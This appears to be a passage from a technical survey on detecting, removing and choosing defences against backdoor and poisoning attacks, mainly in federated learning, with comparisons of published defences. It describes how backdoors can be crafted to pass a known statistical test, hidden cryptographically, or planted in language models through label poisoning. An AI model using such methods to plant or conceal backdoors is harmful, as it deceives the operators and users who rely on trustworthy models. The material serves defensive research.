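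Detection would be easy if the defender knew the set. If a tenth of the data were poisoned, 100 training examples would include about ten from the set, compared with 0.1 on average in clean data. A detector that flagged the data when it found three or more would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. Keeping the detector secret would not help, because this attacker chooses its set at random and does not need to know anything about the detector.

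Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when there are few enough possible data points. With ten possible points and half the data poisoned, about 1,060 examples guarantee an error below 0.1. For Iris, with the same share poisoned, the guarantee starts at about $10^{14}$ examples, so at least 60 examples are necessary but 60 may be far too few.

### A backdoor built to pass a known test

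A small example shows how an attacker can exploit a particular test. Each data point lies in the plane and has a label of +1 or −1. Points labelled +1 cluster around (1, 1) and points labelled −1 around (−1, −1), so a good classifier checks whether the two coordinates sum to more than zero.

The detector multiplies each point by its label and measures how far the result lies along a fixed direction, (0.981, 0.196). On clean data these measurements follow a bell curve with mean 1.177. The detector then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the dataset's measurements fit that curve.

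The attacker knows the direction. It moves points from around (1, 1) to around (−1.70, 2.50) and relabels them −1, and it does the mirror image with the other class. A moved point still has a typical measurement of

$$-1\times(-1.70\times0.981+2.50\times0.196)\approx1.18 ,$$

so the bell curve does not change. A clean classifier would label the moved points +1, because −1.70 + 2.50 is positive, but the poisoned data teach it to label them −1. Pichler and colleagues poisoned about half of 150 points in this way. The classifier's boundary moved, and the test found nothing unusual (a p-value of 0.24).

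A test along the vertical axis would have detected this attack, because the clean measurements centre on 1 along that axis and the poisoned ones on −2.5. But an attacker who expected that test could have moved the points differently.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's worst case ranges over clean data as well as attacks. In the proof, the clean data is drawn so that every possible data point is equally likely, which for images means static with random labels. No model could learn anything from such data, and no operator would train on it.

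The problem partly remains with more realistic data, because the birthday argument works for any clean distribution in which every individual example is very unlikely, and that probably includes photographs. The attacker's examples would then be ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that the attacker has made more common than they should be, which would probably do little harm. The theorem counts any $P_b$ far enough from $P_0$ as a backdoor, whether or not it makes the model misbehave. It is therefore stronger evidence that nobody can detect every departure from clean data than that nobody can detect every harmful backdoor.

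Restricting the allowed pairs of distributions can make detection feasible again. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a general method can learn to recognise unfamiliar data under the allowed pairs, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows $P_b$. They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data, the attack or both, but accept that detection can work in specific situations.

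The theorem also does not cover removal. An operator could remove any backdoor, without finding out whether there was one, by resetting the model's parameters to random values. Fenaux and colleagues point out that the difficulty is removing the backdoor while keeping the model's accuracy.

Unlike a detector that examines one finished model, a federated server receives each client's update separately, so poisoned data do not come mixed with everyone else's, and it can compare clients in every round. But its task is harder in other ways, because a malicious client can tamper with the update itself and honest clients' data do not all come from one $P_0$.

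No attack beat the combined defences in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. This is compatible with the theorem because the defences limit and remove backdoors without deciding whether one exists. They also assume that only a minority of clients are malicious and that some clean data is available. They have faced only a limited number of attacks, so an untested one may still beat them.

### Backdoors as natural features

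Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with an example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify any picture as a cat if they added a hat to it. The labels on the altered pictures were still correct, and cats in hats can appear in ordinary photographs.

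Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Their argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, but the examples are much closer to real data than static is.

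They sorted existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption can fail:

- Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network. An attacker who knows this can design examples that do not separate.
- The trigger has a particular size or shape. A hat does not fit most such descriptions.
- Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data. An attacker who leaves the labels correct can get round this.
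- The features that matter for accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker can poison. In real datasets, many useful features are rare.

The last of these concerns the clean data, so it can fail even if the attacker does nothing clever.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when the training data contains $k$ other such examples. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of adding one more. To illustrate, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

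The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature is appealing because an attacker who breaks it has a worse trigger than some natural feature would have been. A federated server cannot use the method directly, though, because the method requires examining the training examples, which stay with the clients.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Some backdoors would be undetectable even to someone who knew exactly how the attacker had made them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main constructions. In both, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any input to get the output it wants.

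The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the original. Fine-tuning does not remove this backdoor.

The second backdoor withstands inspection of every parameter, but applies to a simpler model. The model first computes many features of the form $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$, where each $g$ is a random vector, and then trains a linear classifier on them. The attacker follows the training procedure except when drawing the random vectors. It picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g$ so that $g\cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and flips the classifier's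 answer. Telling these vectors from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests.

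*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Here the secret vector has the opposite effect, and adding it to an input barely changes the output. Honest networks of this kind also have such vectors, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time, so the attacker's only advantage is knowing one. The backdoored and honest networks are therefore close in total variation distance, and a defender could not reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. The paper also reports that, in the 2022 cosine construction, anyone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

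These results matter most to someone who buys a finished model. A malicious client in federated learning usually has much less control, because the server chooses the network's design and draws its initial random parameters, and other clients keep changing the model. The 2020 hardness proof by Wang and colleagues does not rule out detection in practice, because it concerns worst-case networks.

Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. If training on some number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too.

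Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. The result applies to working out the trigger rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, which a federated server does not normally have. The proof also excludes attackers who tamper with the model directly, as a malicious client can.

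### When the attacker does not choose everything

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found that defence becomes possible if chance picks the trigger. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
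3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no chance, because the two functions disagree about $x^*$ and nothing would show which is the original. Choosing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, because the attacker has to commit to $f$ before knowing where the backdoor will go.

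The defender relearns the function from small samples. It labels random inputs using the function it received, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, so it probably contains none of the inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

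How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable success rate is one minus a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, or one half if that is higher. When $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5%. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a function that makes an exception for so few inputs has to be unusual.

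For large neural networks the guarantee is weak, since their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. Computing time is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide the exception. But for small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the yes-or-no tests an input goes through before it reaches an answer. A random input has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a given answer 30 tests deep, so an input that gets there is suspicious.

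*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the attacker chooses the input but has no control over the true distribution of data. Its defence removes a backdoor's effect without looking for the backdoor. Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, $y=2x+1$, and a backdoored model returns 100 at $x=3$. The defender queries the model at $x=1$ and $x=2$ instead, gets 3 and 5, and extends the line to get 7 at $x=3$. In general, the defender queries random points on a line through the input, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. The model has to be accurate on most inputs to be worth using, so most of the answers to these queries are correct.

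The defence needs no assumption about the attack except that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check on test data. It does need the correct answers to have a simple form, such as a nearly linear function or a polynomial. Extending the line magnifies errors, so in the basic version with 100 input variables, the model's ordinary answers must be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the defender wants to guarantee. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because for arbitrary data this kind of repair takes at least as much work as training a new model.

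### Which assumptions are mild

A defence can therefore work without a description of the attack, but only if it assumes something else. An assumption is mild if an attacker cannot break it just by changing the attack's design.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Most clients are honest | The attacker gains control of more clients |
| The server has some clean data | The attacker corrupts the operator's own data |
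| Honest updates are similar, or correct answers have a simple form | The data are different, with or without an attacker |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | The attacker accepts a weaker backdoor |
| Chance picks the trigger | The attacker picks it |
| Malicious clients send similar updates | The attacker uses one client or varies the updates |
| The trigger is a small, fixed patch | The attacker uses something else, such as the colour of a car |

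An honest majority is a mild assumption for a large app, because the attacker needs money or access to add each client. It doesn't restrict what the malicious clients do. Assuming clean data is milder still in one respect, because the operator can arrange to have them. Besides a trusted client's data, Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or examples from users who agree to share them, and they consider 1% to 4% of the total training data a reasonable amount. With much more, the operator could train a good model alone and would not need federated learning.

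Assumptions about honest data are harder to rank. An attacker cannot break them, but they may be false from the start. For example, honest updates are often assumed to be similar, which is often untrue when clients' data are uneven. An operator can at least check for this before any attack. The last two assumptions in the table in effect specify an attack, and an attacker who learns of them can often switch to another with little effort. Assuming that the trigger is random does not specify an attack, but the assumption fails when the attacker's goal determines the trigger, as it does for someone who wants green cars misclassified.

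The theorem by Pichler and colleagues still applies even under the mild assumptions. Its bound stays the same regardless of how much clean data the detector has or how small a share of the training data the attacker poisons. An operator who relies on an honest majority and some clean data should therefore use them to limit and remove backdoors in every round or before every release, without waiting for a detector to find one.

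## Ways to choose a defence when the attack is unknown

An operator who plans to limit and remove backdoors still has to choose a specific defence and its settings before seeing an attack. Decision theory has simple rules for this choice. The operator lists the available defences and the attacks it might face, scores each defence against each attack, and picks one according to how cautious it wants to be. Some researchers instead have the server learn a defence from simulated attacks and, in some cases, adjust it during training.

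### A decision table for five defences

Li and colleagues published enough results to fill in such a table. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and compared their adaptive defence with five fixed ones: plain averaging, the trimmed mean, FLTrust (which compares clients' updates with the server's own), clipping followed by the median, and FLTrust followed by NeuroClip.

NeuroClip repairs a model by capping the signals its neurons pass on. With a cap of 7, a signal of 30 becomes 7 and a signal of 3 stays the same. Triggers often work by making some neurons produce much larger signals than ordinary inputs do, so a cap can weaken a backdoor without changing much else. Li and colleagues cite *MM-BD* (2022) for the method, which removed most backdoors in that paper's experiments using a few clean examples. The cap can be hard to set. When Li and colleagues used NeuroClip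 alone against a distributed trigger, caps of 10 and 6 left the backdoor working more than 99% of the time. A cap of 1 removed it but cut main-task accuracy to 25%.

The table below covers seven conditions. IPM stands for inner product manipulation, and the Fang attack tailors its updates to the aggregation rule. Each score is main-task accuracy minus backdoor success rate, both as fractions. A negative score means the backdoor works more often than the model classifies ordinary images correctly.

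| Defence | No attack | IPM | Fang | Single trigger | Distributed trigger | IPM + single | Fang + distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.61 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| Clipping + median | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
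| FLTrust + NeuroClip | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.66 | −0.24 |

An operator could apply any of these rules:

- **Worst case:** pick the defence whose lowest score is highest.
- **Equal weights:** treat the seven conditions as equally likely and pick the highest average.
- **Least regret:** for each condition, work out how far a defence falls short of the best one available, then pick the defence whose largest shortfall is smallest.

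For example, clipping with the median scores −0.07 against IPM combined with a single trigger, while FLTrust with NeuroClip scores 0.66. The regret of clipping with the median against this attack is 0.72, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Defence | Worst score | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.51 | −0.03 | 1.17 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.36 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| FLTrust | −0.31 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
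| Clipping + median | **−0.15** | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| FLTrust + NeuroClip | −0.33 | **0.35** | **0.25** |

The worst-case rule picks clipping with the median, and the other two pick FLTrust with NeuroClip. Both choices have serious weaknesses. Clipping with the median has an accuracy of only 0.53 even without an attack, and FLTrust with NeuroClip fails to stop the distributed trigger 99% of the time.

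Under the least-regret rule, that failure counts for little because the other defences also do badly against the distributed trigger. The best of them, plain averaging, scores −0.08, only 0.25 above FLTrust with NeuroClip. Regret is measured against the alternatives on the list, so it can be small even when every defence on the list fails. No rule for choosing among these five defences could have produced a good result against the distributed trigger.

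### How much the choice depends on the table

The preference for FLTrust with NeuroClip does not depend on exactly equal weights. If the operator expects only a single trigger or a distributed one, FLTrust with NeuroClip has the best average until the chance of a distributed trigger exceeds about three-quarters. Above that, clipping with the median has a better average.

The worst-case choice is more fragile because it depends on how the score weighs accuracy against backdoor success. Li and colleagues used the same difference to tune the two combined defences, but there is no particular reason for a point of accuracy to offset exactly one point of backdoor success. If backdoor success counts half as much, the worst-case rule picks FLTrust alone, against which a single trigger succeeded every time.

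The score also ranks useless models too highly. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has an accuracy of 0.1 and a backdoor success rate of 0.1, so it scores zero under every condition and beats all five defences by the worst-case rule. NeuroClip with a cap of 1 would score 0.25 against the distributed trigger, better than any defence in that column, even though its model is wrong three times out of four. An operator would do better to set a minimum acceptable accuracy first and compare backdoor success only among defences that reach it. If the minimum were 0.6 without an attack, clipping with the median would be excluded, and FLTrust alone would rank first by the worst-case rule, slightly ahead of FLTrust with NeuroClip.

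That margin of about 0.02 is too small to rely on. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes the comparison between defences fairer but does not show how much the scores would vary between runs. Several of the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

The column headings can also mislead, because the distributed-trigger condition had 20 malicious clients while the single-trigger condition had 5. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger.

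They made that comparison themselves in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every setting where they measured it, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. When they kept the attackers the same and tuned the split and whole triggers alike, splitting the trigger changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Whether splitting helped depended partly on where the pieces were. A compact layout brought no gain, but pieces in the corners of the image did better than the whole trigger on three datasets. The main comparison used plain averaging, so these experiments do not explain exactly why FLTrust with NeuroClip failed, but they make it likely that the extra attackers contributed substantially.

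An operator might therefore care less about whether a trigger is split than about how many clients an attacker could control. If the operator is confident that nobody can control a fifth of the clients, it could reasonably leave out both columns with distributed triggers. FLTrust with NeuroClip then ranks first under all three rules, with a worst score of 0.57. This assumes that this combination would stop a distributed trigger planted by fewer clients, which Li and colleagues did not test.

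The table also leaves out attacks that would change the answer. The backdoor attacker that practises against a defence beforehand, which defeated NeuroClip and pruning when each was used alone, also got past two combined defences, clipping with the median and FLTrust with NeuroClip, even though only 5 clients were malicious. Li and colleagues report this result only in a graph, but adding it to the table would remove much of the apparent advantage of FLTrust with NeuroClip. A decision table can help an operator weigh known attacks against one another, but someone still has to decide which attacks to include.

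### The best fixed defence on average

Li and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The server leads by choosing a defence policy, a rule that sets the defence in each round based on the current model. The attacker then chooses the best attack against that policy.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the defence policy, and let $\xi$ be the attack type, meaning the attacker's objective, method and settings. $J_D(\theta,\phi,\xi)$ is the defender's expected total reward over training when an attacker of type $\xi$ uses attack policy $\phi$, and $J_A$ is the attacker's. The server does not know $\xi$, so it assigns a probability to each type it can think of. If $Q$ is that distribution, a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium solves

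$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}\big[J_D(\theta,\phi_\xi^*,\xi)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \phi_\xi^*\in\arg\max_\phi J_A(\theta,\phi,\xi).$$

The server picks the policy that does best on average over attack types, assuming that each type of attacker will respond as well as it can. The equal-weights rule is a simple version in which every condition has the same probability and attackers do not respond to the defence.

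Li and colleagues suggest that $Q$ could include every attack reported so far, weighted by how often it has occurred. But few operators have a reliable record of real attacks on federated learning. The research literature is a poor substitute, because researchers choose attacks that are new or easy to reproduce, which may not be the ones criminals use. The Bayesian policy also stays the same throughout training, even if incoming updates make one attack type look much more likely than another.

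### A defence trained to adjust

Their alternative, the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, chooses a starting policy that will do well after an adjustment. The server runs the policy for a while and records the models, its own actions and the clients' updates. Call this record $\tau$. From $\tau$ the server estimates $\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau)$, the direction in which to change the policy to raise its reward, and takes a step of size $\eta$. The adjusted policy is

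$$\theta'(\tau)=\theta+\eta\,\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),$$

and the equilibrium solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{\tau}\big[J_D(\theta'(\tau),\phi_\xi^*,\xi)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \phi_\xi^*\in\arg\max_\phi\mathbb E_{\tau}\big[J_A(\theta'(\tau),\phi,\xi)\big].$$

The attacker now responds to the adjusted policy. The definition uses one step for simplicity, while the experiments use several.

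A small invented example shows how different the starting policy can be. Suppose a defence has a single setting, $x$. Attack A does harm $(x-1)^2$, attack B does harm $3(x-5)^2$, and they are equally likely. The best fixed setting is 4, where the average harm is 6. Now let the server take one step of size 1/6 in the direction that reduces harm. If it starts at 1 and faces A, it is already at the best setting and stays there. If it faces B, the step takes it to

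$$1-\tfrac16\cdot 6\,(1-5)=5,$$

which is the best setting for B. The harm after adjustment is zero either way.

Before it adjusts, though, a server that starts at 1 and faces B suffers harm of 48, compared with 3 at the fixed setting. The equilibrium definition leaves out this harm because it includes only the adjusted policy's reward. This omission matters most for a backdoor, which can become established before the server has adapted.

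Li and colleagues train the policy in a simulation with 10 clients, using images generated from a small sample of real ones. The policy controls three settings: a limit on the length of updates, the share of values that a trimmed mean discards, and either the cap for NeuroClip or the amount of pruning. Learning can find better combinations of these settings than hand-tuning can, and change them from round to round, but it is limited to the kinds of defence it is given.

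They prove that their algorithm converges to an approximate version of the equilibrium. The proof assumes that whatever benefits the attacker hurts the defender in proportion. This assumption fits an untargeted attacker well, but a backdoor attacker usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, just as the defender does.

### The bound for unseen attacks

The real attack may not be one of those in the simulation. Suppose the policy has trained against $m$ attacks, and let $\hat V(\theta)$ be its average reward against them after adjustment. Let $\hat V_{m+1}(\theta)$ be its reward against a new attack. The difference between the two rewards depends on how differently the attacks affect a whole training run, through the malicious updates and the models that follow from them. Let $\bar D$ be the average total variation distance between the new attack and each of the $m$ familiar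 ones, and let $D_{\text{mix}}$ be its distance from an even mixture of them. Li and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\hat V_{m+1}(\theta)-\hat V(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2\eta G^2\,\bar D+\big(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\big)\,D_{\text{mix}} .$$

Here $G$ limits how steeply rewards change with the policy, $H$ is the number of rounds, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rounds count less. Both distances range from 0 to 1. If the new attack affects training in nearly the same way as the attacks in the simulation, the defence should do nearly as well against it.

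The bound weakens quickly as the attacks become more different. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 rounds, the last distance is multiplied by about 99. If the reward in each round is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total reward is also about 99, so a distance of 1 makes the bound meaningless.

Distances between whole training runs also tend to be large, because small differences add up. Suppose two attacks differ in each round by a tenth of a standard deviation in one measurement, independently of other rounds. The total variation distance is about 0.04 for one round but about 0.74 for 500. The bound then allows the reward to fall by nearly three-quarters of its maximum. An operator could not calculate the distance without knowing the new attack. The proof also assumes that each attack policy is fixed, so it does not cover an attacker that responds to the adjusted defence.

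### What the adaptive defence achieved

In the decision table, the version of the defence trained against fixed attacks would have an average score of 0.59 and a worst score of 0.39, and would win under all three rules. The comparison is unfair because this version was trained on five of the seven conditions, and the other two are mixtures of attacks from those five. Its scores of 0.69 and 0.48 against the mixtures are still encouraging, since hand-tuned combinations of defences often perform badly against combined attacks.

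The tests on unseen attacks are more informative. Li and colleagues trained another version of their defence against attackers that use reinforcement learning, without including the Fang attack. It did only slightly worse against the Fang attack than a version trained on that attack. In contrast, the version trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly to the reinforcement-learning attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. It seems better to train against a strong, flexible attacker than against a collection of fixed methods, at least for untargeted attacks.

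Both stages of the method are necessary. Under inner product manipulation on CIFAR-10, the policy from the simulation reached 12.8% accuracy without adjustment, which is close to guessing. A policy that adjusted during real training without first training in simulation reached 37.6%. Plain averaging without an attack reached 70.8%. The 12.8% result suggests that the simulation differed a good deal from the real system, and that a server may have little protection until it has adapted. Accuracy also fell when the server had fewer real examples. On MNIST under the same attack, it was 89.5% with 100 examples and 69.0% with 20, partly because the smaller set was missing two of the ten digits.

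Backdoors are the harder test. When the target label was known but the trigger was not, the server tuned its defence on artificial triggers that a neural network had generated to be as damaging as possible. The tuned defence did not stop the real trigger, a simple fixed pattern that still worked nearly half the time at the end of training.

The method reduces the need to guess, because the server does not have to know the exact untargeted attack in advance. Much of the guesswork remains, however, because the operator must choose the simulation's attacks, their probabilities, the triggers and a rough range for the number of malicious clients.

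### Training on one attack and meeting another

An earlier method shows more directly how much the training attacks matter. Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, trained a neural network to combine updates. The server first simulates federated learning on its own test data under chosen attacks, so it knows which updates are malicious. It uses these examples to train the network. During real training, the server compresses the updates and then

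1. takes their median, parameter by parameter, as a first estimate of the honest average;
2. uses the network to give each update $i$ a similarity score $s_i$ between −1 and 1, by comparing it with the estimate;
3. turns the scores into weights that add up to one;
4. sets a weight to zero if it is less than half of what the client would have in an equal average;
5. uses the weighted average as its new estimate and repeats the last three steps.

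The weights in the third step are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{cs_i}}{\sum_j e^{cs_j}},$$

where Wan and Chen set $c$ to 10. An update with a score of 0.9 then gets about 55 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5. If $c$ is zero, every client has the same weight and the method becomes plain averaging. Wan and Chen point out that a smaller $c$ is safer when the real attack differs from the simulated ones, because the server is then less likely to reject honest clients by mistake. The choice of $c$ therefore reflects how far the operator trusts its list of attacks.

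They trained three versions of the defence on CIFAR-10, using a backdoor attack, sign flipping, or both. Here are the results with 4 of 10 clients malicious, averaged over three runs:

| Attacks used in training | Backdoor success under backdoor attack (%) | Accuracy under sign flipping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 13.0 | 59.8 |
| Sign flipping only | 34.2 | 66.6 |
| Both | 38.0 | 44.7 |

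Training on the wrong attack was much better than plain averaging with no defence, under which the backdoor succeeded 91.0% of the time. Wan and Chen suggest that training on sign flipping helps because it changes every parameter, including those a backdoor uses, so a network that learns to check all of them can also detect a backdoor.

Training on both attacks gave the worst result in each column. With one malicious client the three versions were almost equally good, so the problem appears only when there are many attackers. Wan and Chen suggest that a network made more sensitive to one attack may raise more false alarms under the other, and so become more cautious overall. This is a single experiment with two attacks, and a larger network might perform better. Still, an operator cannot assume that adding every known attack to the training set will defend against them all.

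The defence also depended on the trigger in its training examples. When Wan and Chen moved the trigger or changed the gaps in its pattern, the defence still worked against one or two attackers but not reliably against three or four. They propose retraining the network when a new attack becomes known and distributing the retrained network like a security patch, which is sensible but helps only after somebody has discovered the attack.

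### Learning whom to trust

More recent work has tried to learn about clients during training instead of recognising attacks in advance. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, gives each client a trust score that changes from round to round. The server estimates how likely a client is to be malicious from the direction of its update, the update's length, and the update's effect on accuracy on a small validation set. It then uses a Q-network, a neural network that predicts the long-term reward of each possible action, to choose whether to raise, lower or keep the client's score. Clients with higher scores have more influence on the average.

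This approach needs no list of attack types while it is running, but its results so far are poor. On CIFAR-10, with 10 clients and a fifth of the participants malicious, the backdoor succeeded 41.4% of the time on average and main-task accuracy was 61.5%. Palit also measured how well the server separated malicious clients from honest ones, and the score was 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a baseline test, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1.1% in the first round to 42.9% in the fiftieth, so gathering more evidence about the clients did not stop it.

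Palit compared the Q-network with three other ways of controlling trust scores, including random choice. The alternatives had lower backdoor success rates, between 27% and 36%, but their accuracy was about 16%, so those models had barely learned anything. The comparison shows that the Q-network controls trust scores better than these alternatives, but not that the method beats a fixed rule such as Krum or the median.

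Training the Q-network also requires information that a real server lacks. The reward depends partly on the backdoor's success rate and on whether the network lowered the scores of malicious clients. An operator could provide both in a simulation, but would then have to choose which attacks to simulate. Palit presents the method as suitable for secure aggregation and imitates that setting by removing some of the signals. But even the most restricted version uses the direction of each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

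A defence can also miss an attack because its designers did not consider the attacker's objective. Li and colleagues allow for untargeted and targeted attacks, but their targeted attacks are all backdoors. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, studies attackers who try to make a model treat groups of people unfairly. A malicious client might swap the recorded sex of everyone in its data before training. If the resulting model approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women, a server that checks only accuracy and backdoors may not detect the gap of 20 percentage points. In the paper's proposed attacks, malicious clients also add noise to their updates to reduce accuracy, and some versions assign the two tasks to different clients.

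Existing robust defences did not reliably stop these attacks, even when combined with methods for protecting fairness. GuardFed therefore gives each client a trust score based on how far its update is from a reference model and how fairly its model treats different groups in a small clean dataset held by the server. In its reported tests, GuardFed preserved both accuracy and fairness. The operator does not need to know which clients will attack or how they will divide the work, but must decide before training which groups to compare and how to measure fairness between them.
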